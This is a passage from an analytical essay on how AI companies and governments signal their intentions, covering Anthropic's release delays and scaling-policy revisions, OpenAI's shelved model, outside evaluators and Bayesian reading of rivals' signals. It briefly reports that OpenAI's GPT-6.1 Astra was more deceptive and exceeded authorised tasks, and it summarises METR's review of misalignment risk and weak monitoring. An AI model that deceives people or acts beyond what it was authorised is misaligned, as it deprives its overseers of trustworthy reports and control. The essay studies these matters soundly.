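*Decoding Intentions* looked at two attempts by companies to show that they were developing language models responsibly. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a document about the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Anthropic had delayed the release of its chatbot, Claude. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought the system card was less successful as a signal, because OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed it. ChatGPT had appeared to set off a rush among competitors. By waiting until another company had released a comparable product, they argued, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid such "frantic corner-cutting" (quoted in The Decoder, *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*).

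In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out and held it back for fear of starting an arms race, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). He called the decision "very commercially expensive".

Anthropic's decision to wait looks expensive now, but how much a signal reveals depends on the cost its sender expected at the time. In 2022 hardly anyone knew how popular chatbots would become. If Anthropic thought it was giving up a small market, its decision is weaker evidence of its priorities than the eventual loss suggests. A company might also have waited because its product was unfinished or it had too few chips. Amodei's explanation may be right, but he benefits if people believe it.

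*Decoding Intentions* classed the lost revenue as an installment cost, which it described in this case as a fixed cost that the sender can't offset over time. The label fits only part of the loss. Anthropic lost more revenue with each week of delay, but it could have ended those losses at any time by releasing Claude. After the release, it couldn't recover the revenue it had already lost, which made that revenue a sunk cost. The lasting advantage that ChatGPT gained from being first is a better example of an installment cost, because it would continue to harm Anthropic's business in later years.

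None of Anthropic's losses from the delay depended on keeping a promise, so they gave the company no new reason to hold back its next model. The delay was evidence about what Anthropic valued in 2022, but that may not predict its later behaviour, since its leaders' priorities or its need for money could change. The delay also did little to reassure competitors while it lasted, because they may not have known the product existed.

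### The dispute between Altman and Toner

Toner was on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote the paper. Altman objected to it, and the New York Times later described an email in which he said he had reprimanded her. He considered the paper dangerous to OpenAI because the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the company, and he wrote that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. Altman's remark is consistent with signalling theory, since a director has reasons to protect her company that an outside critic lacks.

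According to a New Yorker account that The Decoder summarised, Altman then spoke to directors separately about replacing Toner and misrepresented some of their views to others. He admitted being "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative. The board fired him on 17 November 2023. Staff threatened to leave en masse, and within five days OpenAI agreed to take him back. Toner left the board.

The paper was only a small part of this crisis. In a 2024 interview reported by Hetzner, Toner said the board was "already talking pretty seriously" about firing Altman when the dispute began. She said he had withheld information for years and that directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* mentions other warning signs, including the deployment of GPT-4 in India and complaints from senior employees about Altman's management.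 The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the firing followed a breakdown of trust. According to OpenAI's published summary, the board did not act out of concern about product safety or the pace of development.

The episode is more informative about another of OpenAI's commitments, a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive in order to keep the company to its mission. When the board used that power, the employees' threat to leave reversed the decision within days. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former director, later concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". WilmerHale's finding that the board acted in haste and without warning key stakeholders also suggests a narrower explanation. A better-prepared board might have kept more support, but it would still have needed the staff to stay.

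### Withholding Claude Mythos

To assess what a company has done since then, it helps to ask what it gave up, whether an insincere company would have done the same, whether the company can reverse its decision, and who can check its claims.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its cybersecurity abilities. According to *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so that defenders could prepare before other developers had similar models. This resembled the 2022 delay, except that Anthropic announced its restraint publicly this time.

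Anthropic gave up public sales of the model only briefly. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus complains that the company released it with some guardrails two months later, after its valuation jumped. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that the company's later call for a pause in AI development came days after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Sceptics could see both the decision to withhold the model and the call for a pause as ways to advertise how powerful its models are.

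The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump* distinguishes withholding a model from publicising the decision. A company can withhold a model without publicity, and only the withholding costs it sales. The article also points out that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 normally, although it had cyber abilities similar to those of the model Anthropic withheld. If that release caused no serious harm, Anthropic's caution may have been unnecessary, though it could still have been sincere.

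Marcus's timing argument is weaker than it looks, because a model may be too dangerous to release without guardrails but acceptable with them. Releasing a protected version in June therefore doesn't contradict the warning in April. The publicity was also useful, since software companies needed to know to look for flaws. Still, Anthropic could expect so much attention from its announcement that a less careful company might have done the same. The partners provided a better check than the system card alone because they could try the model themselves.

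### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability, for instance in helping people make biological weapons. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, it would pause development and deployment. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

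Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop software that blocks dangerous requests and answers, and that it activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, in May 2025. It describes the costs of complying as reasonable, so they are only moderately strong evidence of restraint. The promise to pause was potentially a much stronger signal, because a pause would have cost far more and outsiders would have noticed if Anthropic had broken its word.

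But the promise always had an exception. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second, from October 2024, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic nevertheless gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct people who thought so.

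In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. The main changes that Williams and Freund describe are these.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause, subject to the exception | No promise to pause |
| Future safeguards | Start high, with freedom to lower them if competitors don't match them | Start lower, and raise them if competitors do or Anthropic has a clear lead |
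| Security against theft by foreign states | Required at higher levels of ability | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Reporting on risk | Mainly through system cards | Also a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some internal models |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. Its main argument for the change was that one company can't make the industry safe by pausing on its own. If it paused while others continued, it argued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

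A promise to pause is hard to keep when competitors do not pause. Suppose, for illustration, that a company would lose 100 by pausing alone, because customers would leave, but 20 by pausing together with its competitors. If it would lose 40 in trust by breaking its promise, it will keep pausing only if they do too. A promise that depends on what competitors do is therefore easier to believe, but it protects the public only if they cooperate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains some promises of this kind, which apply when the company can be confident that other relevant developers are meeting the same standards. Anthropic would need reliable evidence about their conduct, which raises the same verification problems that states face.

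Anthropic also assessed its own models to decide when the promise applied, and a finding that one had crossed a threshold could force it to spend heavily or stop. Williams and Freund report that the company gave this perverse incentive as another reason for the change. Inconclusive tests made the problem worse. Anthropic says its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests couldn't show that the risk was high either.

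#### How much credibility the revision cost

Changing the policy may have damaged trust in Anthropic's other promises, including new ones. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Williams and Freund were negative at first but later became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also warn that other companies may now weaken their own policies without adding new reporting.

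Both reactions are reasonable because they answer different questions. Anthropic's explanation may well be candid, and candour about a retreat has some value because it invites criticism. But outsiders who had relied on the promise learned that Anthropic could withdraw it before keeping it required a large sacrifice. They should now give less weight to any safety policy that a company can rewrite on its own.

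Anthropic issued four more versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between April and July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside control. Version 3.2, for example, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, request external review of Risk Reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers. An earlier change weakened the policy. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended the security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders.

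The new policy also relies on public goals, which Anthropic grades itself and doesn't treat as firm commitments. On 2 April, five weeks after publishing them, it announced that it had met two, including one to launch ambitious security research projects. A company can meet a goal like that by starting work, whether or not the work succeeds. Anthropic then replaced the research goal with more detailed ones, which should be more informative if outsiders can judge the results. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could also promise a minimum level of staffing or investment. Such a promise would be relatively cheap to keep, and it would be much easier to tell whether Anthropic had broken it.

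### The model OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

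Cancelling a release at that stage is a more direct signal than publishing a policy, because OpenAI had already developed the model and gave up whatever revenue it would have earned from it. The loss is hard to estimate. OpenAI still had other models to sell and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it lost the extra revenue that GPT-6.1 would have brought in until then.

A careless company might have made the same decision. Business customers don't want an AI agent that misleads them or changes files it has no permission to touch, so such a model could have cost OpenAI money even if its managers didn't care about wider safety. The signal would be stronger if the model had been commercially attractive despite its faults, for example because customers rarely noticed them. Outsiders can't tell whether it was, since OpenAI ran the tests and set the standard.

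OpenAI's confirmation that a nearly finished model had failed was unflattering, which makes its explanation somewhat more believable than a claim that every test had gone well. OpenAI (2026) later said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It could make that claim easier to check by publishing the standard before the next test and letting an outside evaluator confirm the result.

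### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work more like insiders. Anthropic (2026) announced its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* and compared the evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in banks. OpenAI (2026) described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
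| Evaluators | Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Company's control over publication | Can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Like the data-centre inspections in the earlier example, this kind of access should be riskier for a dishonest sender, because a company that has misled the public risks exposure as well as leaks. How much riskier depends on what the evaluators can see and publish. A company would risk much less if it could limit the evaluation to its best-run teams or remove the most damaging findings as confidential.

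Some redactions are necessary because a report might explain how to get round a safeguard or reveal how a company trains its models. The public needs to know whether a deletion changes the report's meaning, and the evaluator can say so without revealing what was deleted. Anthropic's policy already requires this for some external reviews of its Risk Reports. A delay can do as much damage as a deletion if the finding appears only after a model has gone on sale. OpenAI's right to request a delay would therefore matter less if it came with a short time limit.

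Either company could end its arrangement, but evaluators who suddenly lost access would probably tell people. Ending access therefore carries a tied-hands cost, provided the evaluators remain free to speak. A gradual reduction in access would be harder to notice. Evaluators may also soften their criticism to keep their access, especially if their organisation's work depends on a few companies. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish, so the METR arrangement shouldn't be taken as evidence about all its outside testing.

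#### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR published a critical review of part of Anthropic's risk report on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the new arrangement. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was low, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

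This difference matters to anyone relying on the claim. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, the reassurance weakens with each more capable version. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

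The criticism makes METR's partial agreement more informative. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a reviewer approves 90% of safe companies. If the reviewer also approves 80% of unsafe ones, its approval raises the reader's estimate that the company is safe to only 53%. If it approves 30% of unsafe ones, the estimate rises to 75%. A company that wants its good results to be believed therefore benefits from an evaluator who is willing to publish bad ones. Anthropic also deserves some credit for giving METR evidence that counted against Anthropic, though much of METR's criticism is that this evidence was weak.

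### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Companies usually have some idea of what a signal will cost them, but the US government could raise the cost of the position Anthropic took in its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

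At first Anthropic mainly risked losing government business, including its Pentagon award. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. The designation also threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors, which may avoid suppliers with this label.

Anthropic kept its position and went to court. A company that wanted only to look principled would have been more likely to give way once the consequences worsened, so Anthropic's persistence is stronger evidence of sincerity than its original request. But standing up to the government may also have pleased some customers and employees, and by suing, Anthropic was trying to recover part of what it had lost. It can still abandon the limits at any time. Outsiders can check the facts of this dispute more easily than the results of a company's internal tests, because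 each side has had to answer the other in court.

#### The government's argument

The Pentagon's concern is serious because armed forces that plan around an AI model have to know it will work during an operation. A supplier that can alter or withdraw the model might disrupt the operation by mistake or because its executives disapprove of it. There is also a democratic argument for the government's position. Voters can remove leaders who misuse the armed forces but not the head of a private company, and few people would want an arms manufacturer to decide which lawful missions the military may carry out.

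Anthropic's continuing influence over its model also makes its limits on the model's use believable. If it handed over a copy that it could neither monitor nor change, it might never learn that the Pentagon had broken the agreement. This control reassures people worried about surveillance, but it also makes the Pentagon dependent on Anthropic, which worries the Pentagon. The two sides could reduce this conflict by having a court or a congressional committee, instead of Anthropic, check how the armed forces use the model.

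None of this settles whether the Pentagon was justified in designating Anthropic a security risk. It could have ended the contract and bought from a company that accepted its terms. The designation went further, and the courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

#### Conflicting rulings

In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

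The government had meanwhile made it more expensive for any company to set similar limits. On 5 June, a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Some policy experts saw the directive as a response to the dispute.

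A signal can disappear when it becomes too costly, as in the earlier example of inspections that even a benign state refused. A company that cares about limits on surveillance will keep as quiet as an indifferent one if asking for them would lose it more business than it is willing to give up. Companies that accept the Pentagon's terms after June 2026 may therefore include some that would have objected when they had less business to lose by it. A company that still insists on limits will reveal a good deal about its priorities, unless it never expected to sell to the government.

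## Reading another side's signals

A government that receives a signal can see what a rival has done, and has to work out from that what kind of rival would have done it.

### Updating an estimate

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that a rival is benign. The rival then opens a data centre to foreign inspectors. The analyst believes that a benign rival would do this 80% of the time and a hostile one 20% of the time. (The numbers are invented.)

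Of 100 rivals like this one, 40 would be benign and 60 hostile. If 32 of the benign rivals and 12 of the hostile ones open their data centres, 32 of the 44 that do so are benign, so the analyst should raise the estimated probability that this rival is benign from 40% to about 73%. If 60% of the hostile rivals, or 36, opened theirs, the estimate would rise only to about 47%.

In general, Bayes' rule gives the new estimate as pb / (pb + (1 − p)h), where p is the analyst's starting estimate that the rival is benign, b is the chance that a benign rival would send the signal, and h is the chance that a hostile one would. The table keeps p at 40% and b at 80%.

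| Chance that a hostile rival would open up | Estimate that the rival is benign if it opens up | Estimate if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 14% |
| 40% | 57% | 18% |
| 60% | 47% | 25% |
| 80% | 40% | 40% |

The last row is a pooling outcome, in which both types respond the same way, so the analyst learns nothing. In the other rows, a refusal is evidence too. It is as strong as an acceptance in the first row, because each response is four times as likely from one type as from the other. In the second and third rows, a refusal is stronger evidence than an acceptance.

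The analyst's time is best spent estimating h, the chance that a hostile rival would have done the same. In the first row, raising b from 80% to 100% would lift the estimate from 73% to 77%, while halving h from 20% to 10% would lift it to 84%. The analyst seldom knows h, but if 20% and 60% seem equally plausible, the right value to use is their average, 40%, which gives an estimate of 57%.

Two careful analysts can still disagree after seeing the same signal. If one starts at 10% and the other at 70%, the signal in the first row moves them to 31% and 90%. After three independent signals of that strength, they would be at 88% and 99%, so their disagreement should shrink as both see more signals.

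### What leaders and intelligence agencies notice

Officials often reason differently. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, compares three accounts of how governments judge an adversary's long-term intentions. In the first, they watch for costly changes in the adversary's armed forces. In the second, they watch for other costly actions, such as signing an arms control treaty or invading a neighbour, and ignore cheap talk. Yarhi-Milo's own account, the selective attention thesis, holds that leaders rely on evidence that is vivid or fits their own theories, while intelligence agencies rely on what they know best, which is usually weapons.

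She tested these accounts on British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan, using interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. Leaders repeatedly drew on their impressions from personal meetings, including the other side's tone of voice and mood. Neville Chamberlain and other British decision-makers took Hitler's private assurances as evidence of his aims. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped transform his view of Soviet intentions, though Gorbachev was also taking very costly steps at the time. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, which was costly and shocking, abruptly changed Carter's mind.

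Colleagues with the same information disagreed. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still believed after the invasion of Afghanistan that the Soviet Union was merely opportunistic. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, never accepted Gorbachev's concessions as reassurance. An official who thinks a hostile state would have made the same concession has set h equal to b. That may be correct for a particular concession, but an official who assumes it about every concession can never learn that a rival has changed.

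Intelligence agencies had a different weakness. They had become expert at counting weapons, which are hard to hide, and they used the counts to infer intentions. In April 1938 Britain's military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939. American estimates of the Soviet Union were sometimes circular, because analysts projected its future forces from assumptions about its intentions and then inferred its intentions from those projections.

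The two groups didn't correct each other well. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of intelligence, recalled having to take into account that the president had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, while he himself had not. Yarhi-Milo found no sign that American leaders in either Cold War case used the formal intelligence estimates to judge Soviet intentions.

Her study examined which evidence people used, but not whether their conclusions were right. All three cases also involve Western democracies judging authoritarian states, so Chinese leaders may read American signals differently. Still, the same division of attention could easily appear in AI policy. An American president may remember that Xi came to the airport in Shenzhen, while the intelligence agencies count China's chips. Neither observation is a reliable guide to China's intentions, because a hostile leader could also come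 to the airport and a peaceful country may also want many chips.

### How people respond in experiments

In a real crisis, a costly signal arrives with a lot of other information, so its effect is hard to isolate. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) used three controlled experiments on sunk costs to isolate it. Quek randomly assigned high resolve to some senders, and senders could then pay a sunk cost before receivers chose whether to give way. Senders with high resolve were more likely to pay, as the theory predicts, so payment was evidence of resolve. But receivers did not give way as the senders had expected.

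Quek calls this a sender-receiver gap. In Quek's later survey experiments, high sunk costs did make a threat more believable, but participants were judging a dispute between two other countries. Receivers in the games had to make a concession themselves, and a person may recognize that an opponent is serious and still refuse to yield. The receivers may therefore have understood the message, which suggests that a government can't infer that a rival has misunderstood its signal just because the rival won't back down.

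*How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) reports a conjoint experiment on the beliefs of about 2,000 American adults. In this kind of experiment, researchers randomly vary several features of a hypothetical case at once and see which ones change people's answers. Judging such a case is closer to an analyst's work than judging a scenario with a single clue.

Participants gave a lot of weight to a country's capabilities, its stakes in the dispute, its signals and its past actions. Kertzer and colleagues call them "intuitive deterrence theorists" because deterrence theory recommends looking at much the same things. Contrary to a well-known theory that audience costs make democracies' threats more credible, participants thought democracies were less resolved than autocracies. A group of elite decision-makers shared this view and interpreted costly signals much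 as the public did. An American president who relies on the prospect of angry voters to make a threat believable may therefore fail to convince foreign observers.

Average responses to a signal can hide large differences between people. In the study of Israeli legislators, Yarhi-Milo and colleagues found that legislators' general outlook on foreign policy affected how credible they found a signal, but their military or political experience did not. An agency that wants to check its reading of a signal may therefore gain more from adding someone who usually disagrees with the team than from adding another veteran.

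#### Bad news convinces more easily than good news

*Quick on the Draw* describes a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public. When another state mobilised a small part of its army, respondents took this as credible evidence of hostility, but they didn't see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. The study attributes the difference to negativity bias, a tendency to give bad news more weight than good.

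Some of this caution may be sensible. A hostile state can withdraw its troops to lull a neighbour and send them back later. But a peaceful state may also mobilise a few units out of fear, and people seem less ready to consider that possibility.

Some mistakes can also do more harm than others, which is a good reason to act cautiously without changing the estimate. Suppose that trusting a hostile rival would do a government 90 units of harm and distrusting a benign one would do it 10. The government should then trust the rival only if the rival is more than 90% likely to be benign. If the analyst has already lowered the estimate from 92% to 80% to be safe, the government will be cautious twice over and distrust a rival it should have trusted. Analysts should report what they believe and let decision-makers weigh the stakes.

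### Can friendly talk carry information?

Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue in *Costly Concealment* that a hostile government posing as friendly has to plan and carry out its hostile policy without outsiders noticing, which is costly. They therefore disagree with the usual view that a rival's friendly speeches are cheap talk and that an analyst should ignore them.

A government planning something hostile needs many people to talk to each other, and any of them may give the plan away. The government can reduce this danger by watching its staff and restricting what they tell one another, but then the plan suffers. Suppose the plan would be worth 20 to the government if nobody found out, and exposure would reduce that by 25. If staff can talk freely, the chance of exposure is 60% and the plan is worth 5 on average. Strict secrecy cuts the chance to 10% but also lowers the value of an undetected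 plan to 9, so the plan is worth 6.5 on average. If honest cooperation would bring the government 7, it does better to cooperate.

Outsiders can learn from this even if some hostile governments go ahead. Suppose the analyst who thinks a rival is 40% likely to be benign sees it keep up a friendly public line for a year, with no sign of a hostile plan. If a hostile plan in that country would have come to light 60% of the time, the quiet year should raise the estimate to about 63%. If the country is so closed that outsiders would have discovered only 10% of such plans, the estimate should rise to only about 43%.

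Yoder and Spaniel illustrate their argument with Germany's reassurances in July 1914. The case also shows how short a deception may need to be. Germany secretly promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia on 5 July, the Kaiser then left for his summer cruise, and Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum on 23 July. Deceiving others for under three weeks, when few people know the plan, is much easier than doing so for years.

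The argument is persuasive within limits, but a single friendly speech is still weak evidence between adversaries. An analyst learns more from a long period in which hostile plans would probably have come to light but didn't. The theory doesn't support Chamberlain's trust in Hitler's private assurances, because Hitler could give them without anyone being able to compare them with his plans.

For AI, a clean record has the same weakness as whistleblowing. It is good evidence if a hostile project would need a thousand engineers in a country with a free press, but much weaker evidence if a small, closely watched team could do the work with AI's help.

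### Signals nobody meant to send

People also see intentions where there are none. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* describes this as an evolved habit and warns that automation will trigger it more often, since automated systems can do damage that nobody planned. Knowing that a machine made the mistake may not calm the victim. The article cites research suggesting that national security experts are more inclined to escalate after an error by an AI system than after a human error, because they want to punish the rival for delegating a lethal decision to a machine.

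#### AlphaGo and the Chinese military

A company can also send a message to an audience it didn't have in mind, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaGo. The Go program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and China's Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017. Observers described the Wuzhen event as a charm offensive by Google, which had withdrawn from the Chinese market in 2010 and was trying to return. Chinese censors banned websites from streaming the match live.

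China's armed forces were more interested in what the program might do in a war. Kania (2017) reports in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that the armed forces, which had usually learned from other countries' wars, held high-level seminars and symposiums about Lee's defeat at Go. Their strategists concluded that AI could become integral to command decisions, and some expected that combat would eventually move too fast for people to keep up.

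In the 2025 dissertation *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Xiao measured how the Chinese military reacted to AlphaGo, using more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. The method, called synthetic control, combines comparable series that an event didn't affect to estimate what would have happened without it. By that estimate, AlphaGo's release led to a significant increase in publications on military AI. Xiao also read the texts closely and found that the Chinese military used DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American power in AI. This evidence shows what military researchers published, which may differ from what commanders believed. Researchers may also have cited AlphaGo to win support for their own projects.

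The Chinese researchers were right to see AlphaGo as good evidence that the technique worked and that an American-owned company had mastered it. It was weaker evidence about command in war, because Go has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board. It was hardly any evidence of what the US government intended, since Google would have wanted a famous victory whether the government's plans were peaceful or aggressive. Their mistake was to treat a company's achievement as though the state had produced it and would control its use.

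The reaction then became a signal to Americans. Kania thought it raised questions about whether China would differ from the United States over keeping people in control of weapons. The board game had given both governments cause for concern, although neither had meant to send the other a signal.

An analyst in Beijing now has better reasons to connect a Google model with the Pentagon, given Google's Pentagon award and the June 2026 directive on AI suppliers. But the analyst still needs evidence about that particular model, such as a contract or a deployment, because Google also releases models simply to sell them.

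#### Civilian investment that looks military

In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) points out that general-purpose AI models make it easier to turn a civilian system to military use. Spending on AI is therefore poor evidence of a rival's intentions by itself. If a benign rival would build large data centres 90% of the time and a hostile one 95% of the time, an observer who sees them under construction should lower a 40% estimate that the rival is benign to only 39%.

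Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, identifies two features of a country that make civilian and military purposes harder to tell apart: how far private companies have to serve the state's aims, and how closely the civilian and military industries depend on each other. Both have increased in China. According to CSET, Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion has encouraged the armed forces and state-owned defence companies to work more closely with the civilian sector. So American suspicion of a Chinese AI company may reflect real ties as well as bias.

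Kot argues that this change helped reshape American export policy. From the 1990s the United States approved exports to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. As officials found civilian and military uses harder to separate, they moved towards restricting the whole country, including through the October 2022 controls on advanced chips. The thesis relies on one case, and Kot advises caution about applying it elsewhere.

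The new controls were as ambiguous as the investments that prompted them. American officials said the controls were aimed at China's military and weren't meant to stifle its economy, but some analysts saw an open attempt to stop China from becoming an economic equal. Restricting a whole country's access to a general-purpose technology is consistent with both explanations. An American analyst who reads Chinese data centres as preparation for war should expect a Chinese analyst to read American chip controls in a similar way.

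#### When software does the reading

The side receiving a signal may also increasingly depend on AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* reports that the Chinese military is interested in systems that process huge amounts of public data to support strategic decisions. CSET warns that relying on AI to interpret world events could complicate earlier approaches to controlling escalation.

Such a system might weigh signals by how often they occur and ignore how costly they were to send, so that a thousand hostile posts outweigh one withdrawn missile battery. Its training data on past crises may also include nothing comparable to a government opening its data centres. An agency that uses such software should at least be able to trace a warning to the original evidence, so that an analyst can check whether the evidence is genuine and whether a peaceful rival might have produced it too.

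### A procedure for analysts

An analyst can avoid some of these errors more easily by working in a fixed order and writing down each step. Suppose a rival announces that a data centre it was building for its armed forces will serve hospitals instead, and invites foreign visitors to see it. The analyst starts with an estimated 40% chance that the rival is benign.

1. Identify the sender. A health minister may have announced the change without the army's agreement, or a company may have lost a military contract and be looking for new customers. If the analyst can't establish that the national leadership made the decision, it is weak evidence about the leadership's intentions.

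2. List the costs, and who bears them. Refitting the building costs money that the rival won't get back. The visits may expose secrets, and the armed forces lose computing power. The analyst should estimate each cost for a hostile government in particular. If the army has a second site, it loses very little.

3. Find innocent and hostile explanations, and put numbers on them. A benign government might want better hospitals or a calmer neighbour. A hostile one might be disposing of old chips or hiding a move to another site. If the analyst thinks a benign government would take this step half the time and a hostile one a quarter of the time, the estimate rises from 40% to 57%. A colleague with a different outlook should make the same judgment separately before they compare answers.

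4. Look for contrary signals. Suppose a military institute ordered a large number of chips in the same month, and a hostile government was twice as likely to place such an order as a benign one. This brings the estimate back to 40%. The analyst should search just as hard for reassuring evidence when the first signal is alarming, because bad news needs less help to be believed.

5. State what would change the judgment, before it happens. The analyst might write that proof of a second military site would lower the estimate to 20%, and that a year of unrestricted visits would raise it to 70%. If no plausible event would change the estimate, the analyst is no longer drawing on evidence. Officials can test the list in a tabletop exercise.

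6. Record the judgment for review. The note should give the date, the estimate, the reasons and the name of anyone who disagreed. A rival's intentions may never become clear, so it should also include predictions that someone can check, for example a 70% chance that hospitals will be using the data centre within a year. If only four in ten of an analyst's 70% predictions come true, the agency knows that the analyst has been too confident and can adjust for it the next time a rival sends a signal.
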